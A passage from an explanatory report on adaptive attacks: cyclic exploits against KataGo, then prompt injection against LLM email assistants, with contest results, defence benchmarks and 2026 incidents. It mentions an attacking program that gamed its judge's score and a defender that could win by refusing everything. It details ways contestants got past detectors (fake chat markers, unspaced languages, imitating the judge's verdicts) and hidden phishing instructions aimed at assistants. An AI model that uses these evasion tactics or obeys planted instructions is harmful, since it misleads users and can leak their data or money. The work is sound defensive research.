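For the more realistic test, Tseng and colleagues used an attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it had discovered cyclic groups, and trained it against the final network alone. It also learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU days, under 5% of the defender's total. Most of that total went on teaching KataGo to play Go, so a fairer comparison is with the nine rounds, which added about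 6,600 GPU days. The new attack took roughly a fifth of that.

However, the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and more training did not help. Another independent attacker won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against a lot of search. By contrast, once the original attacker could beat the unprotected KataGo with little search, it soon learned to beat it with much more.

The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. With both at 4,096 visits, the unprotected 2022 network beat the final defended network 66% of the time. Brückner and colleagues' spam filters similarly did a little worse than ordinary ones when nobody attacked. A perfect Go player would be both strong and robust, so the two don't conflict in principle, but a network of limited size and training time may have to give up some of one for the other.

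### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks almost certainly all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Connecting one side of a large ring with the other takes many layers. David Wu suggested that these networks might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large groups.

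Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In a transformer, every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. The program learned entirely from games against itself. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

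The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against it, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's total training was more than four times the transformer's, but most of that was for the earlier attack on KataGo. The additional training took fewer GPU days than training the transformer. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

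Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that the type of network makes some difference. They compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Each played the original attacker 720 times, from 24 openings in which a ring was already forming. The convolutional network lost to the attack 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. But the attacker had trained against KataGo, and they did not train a new one against the mixed network. KataGo's own repairs had done even better against that attacker before newly trained attackers beat them.

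### Why the networks misjudge rings

Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely one. Because both sides in self-play have the same habits, the program may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. For example, KataGo would not learn that its own rings can die if it never tried to trap them.

Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play can't be the whole explanation either. Both of their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games to the cyclic attack. This is weak evidence, since a less skilful network could also lose from these openings for other reasons. But it fits the simpler explanation that rings are rare in ordinary Go, whoever is playing.

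Wu favours an explanation of this kind. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he describes a rule of thumb for telling whether an eye is real. If the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it, the eye is usually false and won't protect the group. The rule can fail for a group that forms a loop, where two eyes that look false may both be real. People also get this wrong at first but usually understand once someone explains it. A network that has seen very few loops applies whatever worked for ordinary groups.

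This would also explain why each repair stopped one attack but not the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' research, Wu lists some of the ways these fights can differ, such as the size of the ring, the size of its eye, whether the stones inside are alive, and how many liberties each group has. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would produce 1,024 kinds of position. An attacker needs only one that KataGo misjudges and has no reason to look for others. Wu therefore thinks it means little which variant an attacker happens to find.

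The gift attack has a different cause. Wu found that the network's predictions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, although the rule decides the game in these positions. The same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, so the network had probably learned that it is always harmless. Another commenter had suggested that the loss might come too many moves ahead for the network to detect, but Wu replied that the mistake takes only two or three moves to play out. A mistake this short is easy to find by reading ahead, which explains why the gift attack failed when KataGo used more search.

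To find the cyclic mistake inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared its internal signals for pairs of positions differing by one stone, which completed or broke the ring. The signals were similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. KataGo's later training on cyclic positions changed the network in much the same places. This indicates where the network handles rings, but not why it misjudges them.

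### How much the defences achieved

Tseng and colleagues used three definitions of robustness, which give somewhat different answers about how well the defences worked.

Under the first, a program is human-robust if no person of ordinary skill could take over at any point and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. All three defences fail this test. Against the cyclic attacks, an amateur could take over and save the game almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring. An expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

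The second definition is the amount of computing needed to train a successful attacker. By this measure, the defences made some progress. The original attack took 2,223 GPU days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The chain of attacks that led to the May 2024 result took 3,671 GPU days and won 75%. But the computing used to train KataGo had nearly doubled over the same period, so the attack's computing fell slightly as a percentage of KataGo's, from 10% to 9%. These figures also cover only the attacks that the researchers tried, and a better method might need less computing.

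The third measure is how quickly extra search protects the program. By this measure, the defences worked well against some attacks, including the gift attack and the independent attacks on the nine-round network. They were much less effective against the strongest cyclic attacks.

Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make KataGo fully robust, and that the main obstacle is the computing needed to find them. Besides faster attack methods, they suggest training against a population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, or letting the defender keep learning while the attacker is still searching. All the attacks described here relied on KataGo staying fixed while they trained.

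### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a later one. In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects that some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will fool the network.

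KataGo has since become stronger, and its training website lists a large network released in April 2026 as its strongest. A smaller network, released in March, learned mostly from KataGo's public training data, which presumably includes the added cyclic positions. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, none of them trained to exploit the others, so a cyclic weakness would not show up in them, just as the first one had not in 2022.

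KataGo is also moving to transformers. Its May 2026 release notes describe experimental support for training them. Later that year, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the analysis service had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer and was seeing "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Ju and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the new networks to judge rings better. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original attacker, and lost most of its games once the attacker had trained against it.

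A 2026 match suggests how much stronger KataGo is in ordinary play than against this attack. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly even. He won two of the three games, apparently without using a cyclic attack. Pelrine had used one to beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

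## Email assistants built on language models under adaptive attack

A hostile message that gets past a spam filter still has to fool a person. An email assistant built on a language model can remove that step, because it reads the mail and may have tools for sending messages, deleting files or changing a calendar. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in an email. The assistant could then forward a confidential figure while its owner thinks it is only summarising the inbox.

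Attackers could once exploit a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into forms meant for data. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the data. As Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, this works because database languages have a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and current models don't reliably keep the two apart.

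An attacker targeting an email assistant writes a message, as a spammer does, and can find the wording by training a program against a fixed copy of the assistant, as researchers did with KataGo.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which Microsoft researchers and others tested defences against people who adapt to them. A simulated user asked an assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them, and each contestant wrote one of the emails in the mailbox. To succeed, that email had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address, although the user had not asked it to send anything. At the hardest of the four levels, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. At two levels the assistant searched the mailbox first, so the attacker's email also had to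 rank among the ten most relevant.

The assistant ran on one of two fairly small models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, with one of these defences:

- Spotlighting puts the emails between markers, replaces the spaces in them with a random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, judges the text of the email.
- An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to look for injections.
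- TaskTracker compares a model's internal signals before and after it reads the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.
- The combined defence uses all four.

Contestants knew in general how the defences worked and could try again without penalty. They couldn't see the assistant's reply, but after each attempt they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had caught it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message.

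In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people registered and contestants made 370,724 submissions. Another 218 people joined for a second phase in March and April, when contestants made 90,916 more submissions. The submissions contained 208,095 different emails.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions, about 3,000, got past the defences and made the assistant send exactly the right message. Detectors caught another 21,400 that would otherwise have done so, and therefore stopped about 88% of the attacks that worked on the model. The assistant used its sending tool in response to 19% of the emails that detectors caught, but only 4% of those they missed. Some of the missed emails were harmless tests, but the gap also suggests a trade-off like the spammer's, in which more effective instructions are easier to detect.

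The table compares the defences. The second column gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest level against GPT-4o-mini, and the third gives an average over all levels in the first phase. The last two columns come from a later test in which Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the original detectors on every email that had made the assistant use its sending tool.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | First-phase attacks detected | Second-phase attacks detected |
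|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported | not a detector | not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All combined | 17% | not reported | 99.8% | not reported |

The LLM judge detected 99.4% of first-phase attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams beat it because they could keep trying. If each email has an independent 0.6% chance of getting past the judge, an attacker who sends 500 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

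Combining the defences helped most but raised false positives. On 1,000 real Enron emails, the judge alone wrongly flagged 5% and the combination 10%, a rate Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for a working product.

### How the contestants adapted

In the first phase, the leading teams often imitated the special markers that separate a user's words from the model's, so that the model mistook part of the email for a new request from the user. One team tailored its attack to each defence, using long invented email threads against the judge and remarks about the progress of the summary against TaskTracker. Since spotlighting replaces spaces, the team wrote its instructions in languages that don't use them, such as Japanese. Another team had a language model reword an email that already worked, and about one in 10 to 15 new versions succeeded.

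For the second phase, the organisers removed the special markers from incoming mail, updated the detectors, gave the assistant stricter instructions and added a blocklist of earlier attacks. To catch reworded copies, they had a language model paraphrase each known attack sentence, then blocked any new sentence that was as close in meaning to the original as the paraphrases were.

Contestants responded with look-alike markers, misspelled keywords and different text formats. Some presented the unwanted action as the natural next step after the summary, and one team imitated the format of the judge's own verdicts. The original Prompt Shield caught far fewer of these attacks than of those in the first phase, though TaskTracker caught more.

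In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. This is encouraging, but contestants had five weeks instead of eight and made only a quarter as many submissions as in the first phase. The organisers also made all their changes at once, so it is unclear which helped most.

The saved attacks also worked on models they had not been aimed at. Of these attacks, 47% worked on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5, although at most 0.2% of the attacks in older tests of agents (models that use tools) had worked on GPT-5.

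### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most published defences had never faced opponents like these contestants. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed or retrained to beat the specific defence being tested. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules.

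Some of the defences added instructions to the model's prompt, and some trained the model on known attacks. Others used a separate classifier, and the rest relied on a check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. MELON, one of these last defences, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action again, the instruction to take it probably came from the email.

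For most of the injection tests, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search. One language model proposes attacks, the target responds to them, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search then builds on the most promising attacks, for up to 800 attempts. They compared this with a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for assistants with tools. The first three columns of figures show how often the attacks succeeded, and the last shows how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed:

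| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
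| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so those tests could not show whether any defence helped. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini but nearly halved the number of tasks the assistant completed. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 to 46 attempts, far fewer than the thousands Lowd and Meek's attackers needed to find good words.

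Training on known attacks did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, according to its developers. The adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

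### Rules for testing a defence

Nasr and colleagues draw several rules from these results:

- Assume that attackers know how the defence works, change their methods to beat it and have plenty of computing power.
- Don't treat success against a fixed collection of old attacks as evidence of security.
- Use automated attacks, but remember that surviving them doesn't prove a defence is sound, and don't build a defence around one of them.
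- Let people attack the defence, tell them how it works, and make it easy for outsiders to try.
- Don't rely on a model alone to decide whether an attack succeeded. One of their attacking programs learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show that it had beaten the defence.

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Barreno and colleagues similarly assumed that spammers might know how a filter works. Researchers who studied altered images learned the importance of adaptive attacks by repeatedly breaking published defences. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that a convincing test must include an attacker who adapts to the defence. Work from the same period found that training a model on attacks gives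 real protection only if the defender keeps computing new ones during training.

Lowd and Meek's test of their retrained spam filter would not meet these rules, because it reused the good words from before the retraining. The tests of KataGo's defences meet most of the rules, and those defences failed repeatedly.

Simple algorithms that follow gradients break the defences of image classifiers more reliably than people can, but they work poorly against language models because an attacker has to replace whole words or word fragments in text. This is why Nasr and colleagues emphasised human attackers so heavily. By 2026, however, automated attackers had started to outperform people.

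### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers can also train a model against an adaptive attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for jailbreaks, with one model playing both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier judges the answer. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer and for refusing a harmless request. Without the second penalty, it could win by refusing everything.

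Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. But the proof counts an answer as safe whenever the scoring model rates it safe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

On one test of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter model originally gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Training it on a fixed set of attacks cut this to 51%, while self-play cut it to 37%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

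Some of the improvement carried over to attack methods not used in training. The success rate of one method, which refines a prompt step by step, fell from 22% to 11%. The success rate of another, which plans a whole conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. These methods adapt to the target, but a new attacker trained against the finished model, like the exploiters in Street Fighter, would be a harder test.

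OpenAI has applied self-play to prompt injection. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, trains against varied defending models. The text GPT-Red controls may be a webpage banner, part of a file or the body of an email. OpenAI rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and for finishing their original task. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

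OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, this model failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. The benchmark doesn't show how the model would do against a new attacker trained to beat it.

Academic researchers have developed similar methods. After each update to the defender, *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for injections that still get through. *CoER* (2026) uses a pool of past opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, and cites Gleave and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots.

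### A new attacker against current models

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind tested current models against a new adaptive attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The attacker consists of 16 agents that work in pairs, exchange notes and can see each other's best attempts. Together they get up to 320 attempts to make the target use a tool that has nothing to do with the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the targets resisted in the following shares of 100 scenarios:

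| Target | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from an earlier public contest succeed against recent Gemini models, so fixed and adaptive tests still give very different results. Results also depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. A company that tests its assistant only with a weaker model could therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant is secure.

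Gemini 4 Argon is still far more robust than the other models in the test. Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models. The actions the attacker wanted were mostly harmless, and a model might have resisted dangerous ones more often. But the experiment shows that better training has not yet solved the problem, and more capable models are also better at carrying out attacks.

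### Limiting what the assistant can do

Another approach is to assume that an email may deceive the model and to limit what the assistant can then do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It plans the assistant's actions from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence them. If the user asks for a summary of two emails, the plan has no step for sending mail, and the text of those emails cannot add one.

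Some tasks require sending a message, so CaMeL records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and ordinary program code checks these records before every action. A rule could, for example, stop the assistant from sending a profit forecast to an address found in an outsider's email. An attacker can't get an exception by rewording the email, because the code applies fixed rules instead of interpreting the text.

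Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. The drop in completed tasks could be larger for tasks that can't be planned in advance. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says, the assistant can't know which actions it needs until it has read the email. Nasr and colleagues didn't test defences like CaMeL because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios, but they note that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

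CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Its developers showed that information can leak through side channels. The system treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a hostile email gives it the authority of a genuine request. Developers also have to write rules for each tool, and a rule that is too loose can allow an attack.

There is little evidence on how well these assistants resist adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every action against a set of permissions. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to target Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, they used a single attack template and a small model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler check, in which program code searches the model's answers for secrets before the user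 sees them. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks with this check in place, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

Email assistants come closer to the conditions that made guarantees possible in poker, because a developer can list the actions an assistant may take and forbid the dangerous ones.

### Attacks on assistants in 2026

Researchers continued to break working assistants in 2026. Salt Labs sent an email containing disguised code to Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. Manus ran the code and warned the user only afterwards, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

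Another attack, MemGhost, uses email to plant a false memory in an assistant. Many assistants keep notes about their users and read them at the start of each session, so one successful email can influence every later conversation. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers trained an attacking model on a copy of an assistant. The attacking model then wrote each email in a single attempt, without testing it on the victim. In 56 new test cases, the full attack worked 87.5% of the time against the OpenClaw assistant running on GPT-5.4 in the background, and 71.4% against another assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

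Limiting how many test messages an attacker can send, as Gmail does, would do little against one who practises on a copy of the system. But the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many of these messages a spam filter would have stopped.

In June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. He thought that training had made injections much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts had been alike and independent, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%, but a better attacker may try something that none of them included. OpenAI has said that it will be working on prompt injection for years to come.

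Criminals have also started using the technique. In October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing email with a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for their assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the instructions could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Hidden text aimed at spam filters only has to make a message look harmless, whereas this text tries to make the assistant recommend it. Barracuda didn't say how common the campaign was or whether it worked.

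Limiting the assistant's tools would not stop this attack, because it only requires the assistant to write a misleading summary. In another of Barracuda's examples, a hidden instruction in an invoice told the assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before the assistant reads a message and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. That person would need to check the request with the supplier, because the attacker may have altered the summary.
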